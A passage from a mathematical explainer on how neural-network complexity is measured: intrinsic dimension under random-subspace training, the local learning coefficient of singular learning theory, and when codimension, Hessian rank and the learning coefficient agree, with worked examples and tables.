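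In direction i, the starting error contributes ½h_iΔ_i² to the loss. A random subspace can't correct every direction at once, and minimizing the loss inside it corrects steep directions more completely because errors there cost more. Cheng and colleagues approximate the share that remains, on average, as z/(h_i + z), where z is the cut-off at which N_eff(z) equals the subspace dimension d. The predicted remaining loss is then

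½ Σ h_iΔ_i² · z/(h_i + z), with N_eff(z) = d.

The predicted threshold is the smallest d that reduces this sum to ε. For ten equally curved directions, the formula gives a remaining share of 1 − d/10, the same as in the problem with ten sums.

If the displacement is spread evenly, every Δ_i² equals R²/D. The sum then simplifies to R²zd/(2D), and setting it equal to ε gives the cut-off

z = 2εD/(R²d).

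This cut-off is D/d times as high as the one in the distance-only formula, so fewer directions count. In the worked example with ε = 0.5, solving N_eff(z) = d together with this equation gives z of about 0.9 and d of about 11, instead of 100.

This predicts the middle of the jump in success rate, so success isn't guaranteed at that size. Solving the random quadratic problem directly gives a success rate of just under 60% with 11 directions and about 90% with 13, so about a dozen random directions are usually enough for this loss.

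With the same spectrum, distance and tolerance, the number of random directions needed still depends on the orientation of the displacement. A start displaced along a single steep direction has an initial loss of 5,000 and needs about 100 random directions. A start displaced only along shallow directions has an initial loss of 0.05, which is already below the tolerance, so it needs none. The distance-only formula gives 100 in all three cases because it assumes the worst orientation.

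Cheng and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial quadratic losses. With evenly spread displacements and five different spectra, the measured midpoints of the jump ranged from 14 to 686 dimensions. The even-spread formula was within 1.1% of every measured midpoint, while the distance-only formula overestimated them by factors of 1.1 to 17.5. Rotating the displacement without changing its length changed the midpoint by up to a factor of 37. The formula with all the Δ_i predicted the midpoint with a median error of 0.45% and a maximum of 5.4%.

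They then took the curvature and displacement from trained networks. For each network, they built a quadratic loss with that curvature, found the best point in each of many random subspaces, and compared the measured midpoint with the predictions. For two of the networks below, they also trained the actual weights in random subspaces. All figures are for random starting points.

| Network | D | Midpoint on quadratic loss | Predicted from all Δ_i | Predicted from even spread | Midpoint in actual training |
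|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 6,634 | 1,478 | 1,480 | 998 | 939 |
| Wider fully connected, MNIST | 109,386 | 151 | 152 | 7 | Not measured |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 19,466 | 431 | 435 | 91 | 6,144 |

The prediction that uses all the Δ_i is excellent for the quadratic losses. The prediction that assumes an even spread is much too low for the second and third networks, whose displacements lie largely along steep directions. Training moves weights where the gradient is large, so we have no reason to expect an even spread.

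### Limits of the quadratic model

The close agreement in the table shows that the formula works for a quadratic loss, but it doesn't show that a quadratic describes the network. In actual training, the small fully connected network needed fewer directions than its quadratic loss did, and the convolutional network needed 14 times as many. The comparison for the convolutional network isn't exact, because Cheng and colleagues drew its random directions separately for each layer. Generating the directions differently halved its midpoint from 6,144 to 3,072. Switching the training algorithm from AdamW to plain gradient descent with momentum raised the midpoint from 6,144 to about 9,700.

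One reason to expect errors is that the Hessian describes the loss near the minimum, while training starts far away, where the curvature may be different. A solution in a random subspace can also lie much further from the start than the minimum does. In the worked example with 11 directions, the best point in the subspace is typically about 27 units from the start, while the minimum is 10 units away. The prediction holds only if the loss stays quadratic over that whole distance. Cheng and colleagues saw similarly large movements in some of their artificial problems.

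Larsen and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They trained a small convolutional network, replaced its outputs with a linear approximation around the trained weights, and returned to the original starting point. When they trained this linearized network in random subspaces, the thresholds were fairly close to those of the full network, on both MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. Unlike a quadratic approximation of the loss, this method still computes the loss from the outputs with the exact formula. The result suggests that the shape of the landscape around one solution can explain much of the threshold, even where a quadratic approximation fails.

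The prediction also gets harder to check as networks grow. For a vision transformer with 1.8 million weights, Cheng and colleagues computed 512 leading curvature directions and treated all the others as equally curved. The formula predicted a midpoint of 123 for this simplified loss, which matched the measured value. But the 512 directions contained only 0.4% of the squared displacement. When the researchers used exact Hessian-vector products instead, none of the few subspaces they tried at the predicted sizes succeeded. Actually training the transformer with Gaussian random directions gave a midpoint of about 600.

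The formula is also hard to use for choosing d in advance, because R and the Δ_i can be measured only once there is a solution. R can also be ambiguous, since two equally good solutions in a flat valley can lie at very different distances from the start. Moving along the valley changes R and therefore the distance-only prediction, but it doesn't affect the formula with all the Δ_i, because h_i is zero there. For the small fully connected network, Cheng and colleagues estimated R and the curvature from a short pilot run. The distance-only rule then chose 2,779 directions, about three times the 939 that training with Gaussian directions had needed.

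Even a correct threshold depends on the target loss. Cheng and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network with 11 million weights on CIFAR-10 and found a midpoint of about 6,000 dimensions. When they retrained the full network with better settings, its loss fell so much that no subspace in the original experiment reached the new target. In a separate comparison with matched settings, training in a subspace of 1,048,576 dimensions (9.4% of D) gave 90.33% test accuracy, compared with 89.95% for ordinary training.

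## The local learning coefficient and the volume of low-loss parameters

Effective dimensionality describes a network well only where the loss is close to quadratic. The loss w⁴ has no curvature at its minimum, so N_eff is 0 for every cut-off, even though any move away from the minimum raises the loss. The learning coefficient can handle such minima because it measures how fast the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum shrinks as the loss tolerance falls.

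### Definition by volume

Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss, and draw a small ball around it in which no setting has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient and m, a whole number from 1 to D, the local multiplicity. The formula comes from algebraic geometry, where λ has the name "real log canonical threshold", and Watanabe brought it into statistics. As Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state the theorem, it holds for any non-negative analytic function, meaning one that equals a power series near every point. It also guarantees that λ is a rational number.

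When m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and dividing ε by 100 divides the volume by 100^λ. A small λ therefore means that many nearby parameter settings are almost as good as w*. Lau and colleagues also express the volume in bits. Specifying the low-loss region within the ball takes −log₂(V(ε)/V_ball) bits, and this number rises by about λ each time ε halves.

### Computing λ by hand

- For w², the loss is below ε when |w| < √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ = ½ and m = 1.
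- For a sum of D independent squares, the region is a ball of radius √ε in D dimensions. Its volume is proportional to ε^(D/2), so λ = D/2 and m = 1.
- For w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼ and m = 1.
- For w₁²w₂², with both parameters between −1 and 1, the condition is |w₁w₂| < √ε. The region is a cross along the two axes, with arms that narrow away from the center. In one quadrant, any w₂ will do as long as w₁ is below √ε, which gives an area of √ε. For larger w₁, w₂ has to be below √ε/w₁, and integrating this adds √ε · log(1/√ε). The four quadrants together have an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). For small ε this is close to 2√ε · log(1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

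The table gives the share of the square [−1, 1]² in which the loss is below ε. In the second and fourth rows, w₂ is free.

| Loss | λ | m | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |
| w₁² | ½ | 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| w₁²w₂² | ½ | 2 | 33% | 5.6% | 0.79% |
| w₁⁴ | ¼ | 1 | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |

When the loss is a product of even powers, w₁^(2k₁) · w₂^(2k₂) and so on, the highest power determines λ, which is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2k_j), and m is the number of parameters raised to that power. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ = ¼ and m = 1.

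Other losses need a change of coordinates first. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, the resolution of singularities, guarantees that new coordinates u_j exist in which any analytic loss is such a product, up to a factor that never reaches zero. The change may also stretch volumes by a factor |u₁|^(h₁) · |u₂|^(h₂) and so on. λ is then the smallest value of

(h_j + 1)/(2k_j)

over all coordinates with k_j above zero, and over all the patches of coordinates that one needs to cover the minimum. For w₁² + w₂², one can set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), and areas stretch by |u|, so k = 1 and h = 1 for u, and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. A second patch with the roles of w₁ and w₂ reversed gives the same answer.

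Watanabe gives the example of a neural network with three parameters, whose loss is (pq + r)² + p²q⁴. Replacing r by s = pq + r leaves volumes unchanged and turns the loss into s² + p²q⁴. When two terms of a loss share no parameters, their coefficients add. The term s² contributes ½ and p²q⁴ contributes ¼, so λ = ¾ at the origin, which is half of D/2 = 1½.

### Why 2λ compares with a dimension

Suppose the loss is the sum of the squares of k of the D parameters and doesn't depend on the rest. The region with loss below ε then has a width proportional to √ε in k directions and a fixed width in the others. Its volume is proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. The solution set has codimension k, so in this case 2λ is the number to compare with a dimension.

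The factor of 2 arises because the loss grows with the square of the distance, so r = √ε behaves like a distance. The volume is proportional to r^(2λ), just as the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius r is proportional to r^k. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compares λ itself to the dimension of a cube, but the cube's side is ε, which is an amount of loss, not a distance in parameter space.

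Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) argue in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that 2λ is the only geometrically meaningful count of effective parameters near a solution. This count can be fractional, such as ½ for w⁴ and 1½ for Watanabe's three-parameter network.

### Regular and singular models

A regular model is one that is not singular. Its loss curves upward in all D directions around the best setting, so λ = D/2 and m = 1. If a singular model can represent the true distribution exactly, its λ is at most D/2.

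Neural networks are singular for several reasons, and these do not all affect λ in the same way. Consider a network with one hidden layer of H units,

f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j),

where w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, a_j is its outgoing weight, and σ is the activation function.

A solution with ten different units has 10! = 3,628,800 copies that differ only in the order of their units. The copies lie apart from each other, and the loss has the same shape around each one, so they multiply the total volume of low-loss parameters but don't lower λ by themselves.

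**Scaling.** The ReLU activation function outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying w_j and b_j by a positive number α and dividing a_j by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Varying α traces out a curve of equally good parameter settings, so each active unit has a free direction and lowers the upper limit on λ by ½. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that swaps work for any activation function, while this scaling fails for others such as tanh. ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries that neither swaps nor scaling account for, according to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025).

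**Unused units.** Besides units whose outgoing weight is zero, a ReLU network can have dead units, whose input is negative for every x in the data. A dead unit always outputs zero, and small changes to any of its weights have no effect.

An unused unit can produce the cross-shaped region from the hand calculations. Suppose the network is a · tanh(bx) and the target output is always zero. For small a and b, the loss is proportional to a²b², so the learning coefficient λ at a = b = 0 is ½ and the multiplicity m is 2, although the unit has two parameters.

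The learning coefficient λ of a singular model depends on the true distribution as well as on the model. Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, study a model of exams in which the probability that student i answers question j correctly depends on a_j(θ_i − b_j). Here θ_i is the student's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how well the question separates strong students from weak ones. With 20 questions and 30 students, the model has 69 parameters, because one student's ability is fixed at zero. Doubling every a_j and halving all abilities and difficulties leaves the probabilities unchanged, which reduces the effective dimension by one. If a_j is zero, the difficulty of question j also has no effect on the probabilities. Their results give λ = 34 near a solution where every question separates students of differing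 ability, and 33.5 near a solution where exactly one question does not.

### The free energy formula

The free energy F is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so a model with a lower free energy predicted the data better. Watanabe proved that

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that does not grow with n,

where L is the average training loss at the best parameter setting w₀, measured as negative log-likelihood per data point.

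The terms in λ and m follow from the volume formula. With n data points, a parameter setting with excess loss K has about e^(−nK) times the likelihood of the best setting, so only settings with K below about 1/n contribute much to the likelihood averaged over the prior. Their volume is V(1/n) ≈ c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm is approximately λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a constant.

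To leading order, F is nL + λ log n, so λ takes the place of D/2 in the Bayesian information criterion. Drton and Plummer's mixture model, fitted to data from a single bell curve, has λ = ¾, so the exact theory's figure of 1.5 is 2λ. The coefficient also governs the average error of Bayesian predictions.

The log log n term grows so slowly that people often leave it out, but it can matter at realistic sample sizes. With 10,000 data points, the usual penalty (D/2) log n for the unused tanh unit is 9.2. Replacing D/2 with λ reduces it to 4.6, and subtracting log log n reduces it to 2.4.

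The theorem has conditions that real networks may not meet. One limits how much the log-likelihood ratio between the best setting and any other can vary relative to its mean. This holds automatically if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data. The loss must also be analytic, and a ReLU network's loss may not be. Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for small ReLU networks and for versions with a smooth activation function, and the estimates differed by less than 0.005. They conclude that the lack of analyticity is probably not a fundamental problem. However, all their estimates were between 0.52 and 0.56, which looks too low. The true functions used at least three active units, whose outgoing weights each change the output in a different way, so λ should be at least 1½.

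### Global and local coefficients

Watanabe's original coefficient is global. It describes the volume of near-optimal settings in the whole parameter space, so it is a property of a model and a true distribution, not of a particular trained network. Lau and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) restricted the volume to a ball around one solution, which only has to be a local minimum, so its loss can be higher than the lowest possible.

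The global coefficient is the smallest of the local coefficients at the best settings, because the region that shrinks most slowly ends up with almost all of the volume. For example, the loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ is zero at −1 and at 1. Near −1 it is about 16(w + 1)², so λ = ½, and near 1 it is about 4(w − 1)⁴, so λ = ¼. The global λ is therefore ¼, and at ε = 0.000001 the region around 1 already has 99% of the low-loss volume.

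Local coefficients can differ even between connected solutions. In Watanabe's three-parameter network, the solution set consists of the p axis and the q axis. On the q axis away from the origin, p²q⁴ behaves like a multiple of p², so λ = 1, while everywhere on the p axis λ = ¾. A ball around such a point on the q axis must therefore exclude the origin. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that enlarging the ball can lower the coefficient but never raise it. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) avoids the choice of radius by defining the local coefficient as the limit as the radius shrinks to zero.

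The free energy formula also holds locally, with L and λ as the loss and coefficient at w*, as long as no equally good setting in the ball has a smaller λ. It describes a trade-off between fit and complexity. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, but its λ is lower by 10. To leading order, A has the lower free energy when 0.01n is less than 10 log n, which is true up to about 9,100 data points. Below that number, the Bayesian posterior (the prior reweighted by how well each setting fits) puts more weight on the region around A, and above it, on the region around B. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, it is an open question whether gradient descent favors the same regions.

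Mathematicians know the exact local learning coefficient for only a few kinds of models, such as deep linear networks. For most trained networks, researchers estimate it by sampling parameter values near the trained ones.

### What λ ignores

The coefficient measures how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases, but not how large the volume is, because the width of a valley affects only the constant c. For example, the losses 100w² and 0.01w² both have λ = ½, although the second valley is 100 times as wide at any tolerance.

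With many parameters, c can matter more than λ. The quadratic loss from the previous section, for example, has ten Hessian eigenvalues of 100 and 990 of 0.001. Its λ is 500, the same as if all 1,000 eigenvalues were 100. But its low-loss volume is larger than in that case by a factor of 100,000^(990/2), which lowers the free energy by about 5,700. With 60,000 data points, the λ log n term is about 5,500. If the 990 small eigenvalues were zero, λ would fall from 500 to 5.

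λ also leaves out any structure that appears only at a finite tolerance. In the table above, w₁²w₂² has slightly more low-loss area than w₁⁴ at ε = 0.01, even though its λ is twice as high. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore propose a coefficient that depends on the tolerance,

λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε.

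They illustrate this with the loss k²w² + w⁴, where k is small. The quadratic term dominates only when ε is far below k⁴. For k = 0.1, λ(ε) is 0.26 at ε = 0.01, 0.36 at ε = 0.0001 and 0.495 at ε = 0.000001. The true λ is ½ for any nonzero k, but at ε = 0.01 the loss behaves almost exactly like w⁴.

Bushnaq and colleagues also replace the training loss with a behavioral loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original. The original network is always at a minimum of this loss, even if its training stopped early. Parameter settings with zero behavioral loss must give the same outputs as the original network on all the training data, whereas two different functions can have the same training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count as 2λ(ε) for the behavioral loss, but how to choose ε remains an open problem.

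*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the volume itself to compare different networks at the same tolerance, which requires c as well as λ. The paper estimates the chance that weights drawn at random from the distribution used to initialize Pythia 31M, a small language model, would land in the region around the trained weights where the model's predictions stay almost the same. The tolerance was an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, of 0.01 nats. The estimated chance was one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits.

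## When codimension, Hessian rank and the learning coefficient agree

The codimension of the solution set, the Hessian rank, and 2λ (twice the local learning coefficient) can all be defined at a single solution. They are equal when the loss around the solution has a simple shape. In general, the Hessian rank is at most 2λ, and 2λ is at most the codimension.

### The agreement theorem

Let K be the excess loss, which is the loss minus its value at a solution w*. Suppose that near w* the solution set is a smooth manifold of codimension c, meaning a curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue without corners or crossings. Suppose also that the loss curves upward in every direction that leaves the set. Then

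codimension = Hessian rank = 2λ = c.

To prove this, choose coordinates near w* that split into c numbers u and D − c numbers v, so that the solution set is exactly where u = 0. On that set K is at its minimum, so both K and its gradient are zero there. By Taylor's theorem, K is then a quadratic form in u,

K(u, v) = uᵀB(u, v)u,

where the matrix B varies continuously. At w*, B is half the Hessian in the u directions, and its eigenvalues are all positive because the loss curves upward. They stay between two positive constants a and b nearby, so

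a|u|² ≤ K(u, v) ≤ b|u|².

The region where K is below ε therefore contains every point with |u| < √(ε/b) and only points with |u| < √(ε/a). The volumes of these two sets are both proportional to ε^(c/2), so λ = c/2. The Hessian rank is c because K curves in the c directions of u and is constant along v. Changing back to the original coordinates changes neither number. For λ, Lau and colleagues show that a smooth change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so the exponent stays the same.

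The three counts can agree even when the solution set is curved. The loss (a² + b² − 1)² is zero on a circle of radius 1, where the Hessian eigenvalues are 8 and 0, so the codimension and the Hessian rank are both 1. For ε < 1, the region with loss below ε is a ring of area 2π√ε. This area scales as ε^(1/2), so the learning coefficient is 1/2, and twice that is also 1.

The counts can agree at several solutions and still differ from one solution to the next. Muta and Imaizumi study a network with three weight matrices and no activation function. It has five inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, one output and 23 weights, and the correct output is always zero. If the other two matrices have full rank, setting the last matrix to zero imposes two constraints. Silencing the network at the middle matrix imposes three, and at the first matrix five. The three counts agree each time, at 2,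 3 and 5, even though the network computes the same function. (The paper lists λ = ½ for the last matrix, but its own formula gives 1. A value of ½ would also contradict the paper's main theorem.)

Some papers build the factor of 2 into the definition of the real log canonical threshold. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a linear subspace of codimension c, which has threshold c under its definition. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) follows the same convention and halves the threshold to get the local learning coefficient.

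### Why the Hessian rank can't exceed 2λ

Many minima have directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic. Muta and Imaizumi handle these with the splitting lemma, which separates the curved directions from the rest. If the Hessian has rank r, there are coordinates u (r numbers) and v (D − r numbers) in which

K = |u|² + g(v).

The leftover term g is never negative, and at w* its value, gradient and second derivatives are all zero.

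For each v near the solution, the implicit function theorem gives a unique nearby u at which the loss is stationary in u, and this point minimizes the loss over the curved directions. The term g(v) is the loss at that minimum. When u is measured from the minimum, the remaining loss is quadratic in u, and rescaling turns it into |u|².

For example, the loss (w₁ + w₂²)² + w₂⁶ has a Hessian of rank 1 at the origin and rises like w₂⁴ along the w₂ axis. But the valley floor follows the curve w₁ = −w₂². Setting u = w₁ + w₂² turns the loss into u² + w₂⁶, so along the floor it rises only like w₂⁶. The correct value of 2λ is therefore 1⅓, while using the fourth-order term along the axis would give 1½.

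Because u and v are separate, their coefficients add:

2λ = r + 2λ_g,

where λ_g is the learning coefficient of g. It can't be negative, so

Hessian rank ≤ 2λ.

Muta and Imaizumi prove this inequality for every local minimum of an analytic population loss. They argue that removing g can only lower the loss, which can only enlarge the low-loss region. They also note that effective dimensionality never exceeds the Hessian rank, so N_eff(z) ≤ 2λ for any cut-off z.

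If the Hessian rank equals 2λ, then λ_g is zero. For an analytic loss, this happens only if g is zero everywhere near w*. The solution set is then exactly u = 0, so the codimension also equals 2λ. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise say that λ is half the Hessian rank only if the loss is locally a sum of quadratic terms.

The splitting also gives an upper limit. The term g can't start with cubic terms, because they change sign when v does and would make g negative on one side. Near the solution, g is therefore at most a constant times |v|⁴. The region where |v|⁴ is below ε is a ball with a radius of ε^(1/4) in D − r dimensions, so λ_g is at most (D − r)/4 and

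2λ ≤ r + (D − r)/2.

A direction without curvature can thus add at most half as much to 2λ as a curved one. This bound is loose for a large network. If the fully connected MNIST network with 199,210 weights had a Hessian rank of 10,000, the two inequalities would show only that 2λ is between 10,000 and 104,605.

Muta and Imaizumi also compared estimates of 2λ with Hessian eigenvalues in small networks that output zero. 2λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues in networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The results for ReLU, which isn't analytic, did not clearly support the inequality.

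### Why 2λ can't exceed the codimension

Now suppose that the solution set is smooth, but the loss may be flat in some directions that leave it. The bound K ≤ b|u|² still holds, because it needs only that K and its gradient vanish on the set. The low-loss region then contains a tube around the solution set whose radius is proportional to √ε, so its volume shrinks no faster than ε^(c/2). Therefore

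2λ ≤ codimension.

*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) takes a version of this result from Watanabe's textbook. If fixing d₁ coordinates keeps the excess loss at zero for all nearby values of the others, then λ ≤ d₁/2. Kurumadani adds that most points of a solution set are smooth in the required sense, so the bound applies widely.

The bound also holds where branches of the solution set cross, if the codimension is that of the largest branch. Any ball around the crossing contains smaller balls around smooth points of that branch, and a ball never has a higher λ than a smaller ball inside it.

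In Kurumadani's main example, the solutions form a smooth line, but the codimension, the Hessian rank and 2λ all differ. Someone picks one of two coins and tosses it twice. The model has three parameters: the bias of each coin and the probability of picking the first. In truth, both coins are fair, so the choice of coin has no effect and the solution set is a line of codimension 2. Shifting the average bias changes the expected number of heads, and the loss rises quadratically. Shifting the biases in opposite directions while keeping the average fixed changes only the spread of the results, by an amount proportional to the square of the shift. The loss depends on the square of that change, so it rises with the fourth power of the shift. The Hessian rank is therefore 1, and 2λ = 1 + ½ = 1½.

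### Testing the inequalities

The last column of the table gives the upper limit r + (D − r)/2.

| Loss | Solution | D | Hessian rank | 2λ | Codimension | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c independent squares | Any | D | c | c | c | (D + c)/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| w₁²w₂² | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1½ |
| w₁²w₂² | Crossing at (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (w₁ + w₂²)² + w₂⁶ | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1⅓ | 2 | 1½ |
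| Kurumadani's two coins | Both coins fair | 3 | 1 | 1½ | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of D fourth powers | 0 | D | 0 | D/2 | D | D/2 |

The loss w₁²w₂² shows that 2λ can equal the codimension even when the Hessian rank is lower. Its solution set is the two axes. Where they cross, the Hessian is zero, but the set has the same dimension as elsewhere. The sum of fourth powers reaches the upper limit, so no tighter limit can be derived from the Hessian rank and D alone.

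The learning coefficient λ can be small even when there is only one solution. If the loss is the sum of the twentieth powers of D parameters, the solution set is a single point with codimension D, but 2λ is only D/10. λ is small here because the loss stays close to zero over a wide region around that point.

The Hessian rank and the codimension can also jump when the loss changes very little. For any positive s, the loss (a² + b² − s)² is zero on a circle of radius √s, and the Hessian rank, the codimension and 2λ are all 1. When s reaches zero, the circle shrinks to a point. The Hessian rank drops to 0 and the codimension rises to 2, while 2λ stays at 1.

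### Crossings in a regression model

The same thing happens in reduced-rank regression, a model that statisticians use. Muta and Imaizumi predict ten outputs from three inputs through two hidden units, without an activation function. The model has 6 incoming and 20 outgoing weights, so D = 26. The correct rule copies the first input to the first output and sets the other outputs to zero. One hidden unit is enough for this, so the second must have no effect.

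| Weights of the second unit | Hessian rank | 2λ | Codimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming zero, outgoing not zero | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Outgoing zero, incoming not zero | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Both zero | 12 | 14 | 14 |

Fitting the rule requires 12 constraints. The second unit has no effect if its three incoming weights are zero or if its ten outgoing weights are zero. The first case adds only two constraints and the second only nine, because the first unit can compensate for one weight in each case. The resulting families of solutions have dimensions 12 and 5, and they cross where both sets of weights are zero. Near the crossing, the second unit's effect is a product of two small quantities, so the loss rises with the fourth power of their size, which the Hessian does not capture. The learning coefficient there equals that of the larger family.

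### Exact fits to a training set

Cooper's theorem about exact fits describes a case where the three measures agree, and it covers almost any smooth network. The training loss is Σ f_i² over n examples with one label each, where f_i is the network's output for example i minus its label.

At an exact fit, all n errors f_i are zero. If their gradients are linearly independent at every exact fit, the implicit function theorem makes the solution set a smooth manifold of codimension n. Cooper uses Sard's theorem to show that this is the typical case. The lists of n errors that occur at some parameter setting with dependent gradients have zero volume in n-dimensional space. If the list of zeros is one of them, there are lists arbitrarily close to it that are not, and adding one of those to the labels makes the gradients independent at every exact fit.

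The Hessian at an exact fit is the sum of the n matrices 2∇f_i∇f_iᵀ. Each has rank 1, and the gradients are linearly independent, so the sum has rank n. By the agreement theorem, 2λ for the training loss is also n. With 1,000 examples, the codimension, the Hessian rank and 2λ are all 1,000, whether the network has ten thousand weights or ten billion. If each label has several components, all three equal n times the number of components, as Cooper notes and *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) restates.

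The theorem allows the solution set to be empty. Cooper proves that exact fits exist for networks whose last hidden layer has at least n units and whose activation function is smooth and zero for negative inputs. According to the 2020 paper, exact fits should exist at much smaller widths.

Cooper also points out that raising the errors to another power leaves the set of exact fits unchanged. With fourth powers instead of squares, the codimension is still n, but the Hessian rank drops to 0 and 2λ drops to n/2. The codimension depends on which functions fit the data, while the Hessian rank and λ also depend on how the loss penalizes errors.

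The small change to the labels can matter when the labels follow a simple rule. Suppose the reduced-rank model trains on two examples with ten outputs each, giving 20 equations. If the labels follow the correct rule exactly, some exact fits have codimension 12. Almost any small change to the labels removes those fits, and the remaining exact fits have codimension 20. Labels with random noise should therefore give a codimension equal to the number of equations.

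### Training loss and population loss

Cooper's count applies to the training loss and grows with every example. The learning coefficient in the free energy formula is a property of the population loss, which doesn't depend on the number of examples n.

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) studies a case with unlimited data, in which a small network generates the labels and a wider one learns them. The wider network has a connected set of solutions in which groups of units share the same incoming weights. The researchers trained 50 networks of width 10, and all reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶.

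The counts for the population loss and the training loss can be very different. For example, a network with 10 inputs, 100 tanh units, one output and no biases has 1,100 weights. Suppose the correct function is a single tanh unit and the labels are noisy. The population loss is minimized when one unit has the right 11 weights and the other 99 have outgoing weights of zero. This gives 110 constraints, and at a typical solution of this kind all three counts are 110. If the network can fit the training data exactly, the counts for the training loss at such a fit are typically 50 with 50 examples and 500 with 500 examples.

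Using the wrong count in the free energy formula would greatly change the penalty λ log n. With 500 examples and the population value λ = 55, the penalty is about 342. Substituting 250, half the count for the training loss, would raise it to about 1,554.

### What subspace training measures

To reach an exact solution, subspace training needs at least as many directions as the codimension of the solution set, however flat the loss is nearby. In practice, training stops at a finite tolerance, and the number of directions it needs is then not determined by the codimension, the Hessian rank or the learning coefficient.

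With 1,000 parameters, the loss |w|² has codimension, Hessian rank and 2λ all equal to 1,000, where λ is the learning coefficient. The loss |w|⁴ is flatter near its minimum and has codimension 1,000, Hessian rank 0 and 2λ = 500. If training starts at distance 1 from the minimum, both losses start at 1. Training in a random d-dimensional subspace can remove, on average, a fraction d/1,000 of the squared distance to the minimum, which gives the following approximate subspace sizes.

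| Target loss | Directions for the bowl | Directions for the flatter loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 750 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 990 | 900 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 990 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The flatter loss requires fewer directions at every positive target, but both columns end at the codimension. The match with 2λ = 500 in the top row is a coincidence.

The gap is much larger when the curvature is unequal. For the quadratic loss with ten eigenvalues of 100 and 990 of 0.001, all three counts are also 1,000, but about a dozen random directions were usually enough at a tolerance of 0.5. Larsen and colleagues simulated a bowl in which half of the eigenvalues were small. Random subspaces began to reach low losses at about D/2 dimensions, as the finite-tolerance formula N_eff(2ε/R²) predicts, although the Hessian had full rank.

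The exact counts are even less informative for a classifier. The fully connected MNIST network has ten outputs, so fitting 50,000 examples exactly by squared error would mean solving 500,000 equations with 199,210 weights, and for typical labels no solution exists. If the network only has to classify every example correctly, the good settings form a region with the full D dimensions, so its codimension is 0. Neither the 500,000 equations nor the codimension of 0 is close to the measured intrinsic dimension of 750.

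Requiring better performance doesn't reliably make the measured dimension a codimension either. When Li and colleagues required performance statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, the measured dimension was nearly D for some well-tuned baselines, but it could drop sharply when restricting the weights to a subspace happened to improve performance slightly.

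## Description length, or complexity in bits

Codimension, Hessian rank and λ count the quantities a solution depends on, but they don't measure how precisely each one has to be set. Description length measures both together. It is the number of bits needed to send a model and the data encoded using it. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the model that minimizes this total, a rule known as the minimum description length principle. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) reviews the theory that grew out of it.

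### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender has the 60,000 MNIST images with their labels, and a receiver has the same images without the labels. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses this setup to measure how well neural networks compress labels. If both sides share a model that gives the correct label probability p, the sender can encode that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with probability ½ takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The total over all labels is the usual classification loss, measured in bits. If the model gives all ten digits equal probability, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and all 60,000 labels take about 199 kilobits.

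A trained network predicts the labels better, but the receiver doesn't have it. In a two-part code, the sender therefore describes the model first and then sends the labels encoded with it:

length = bits for the model + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

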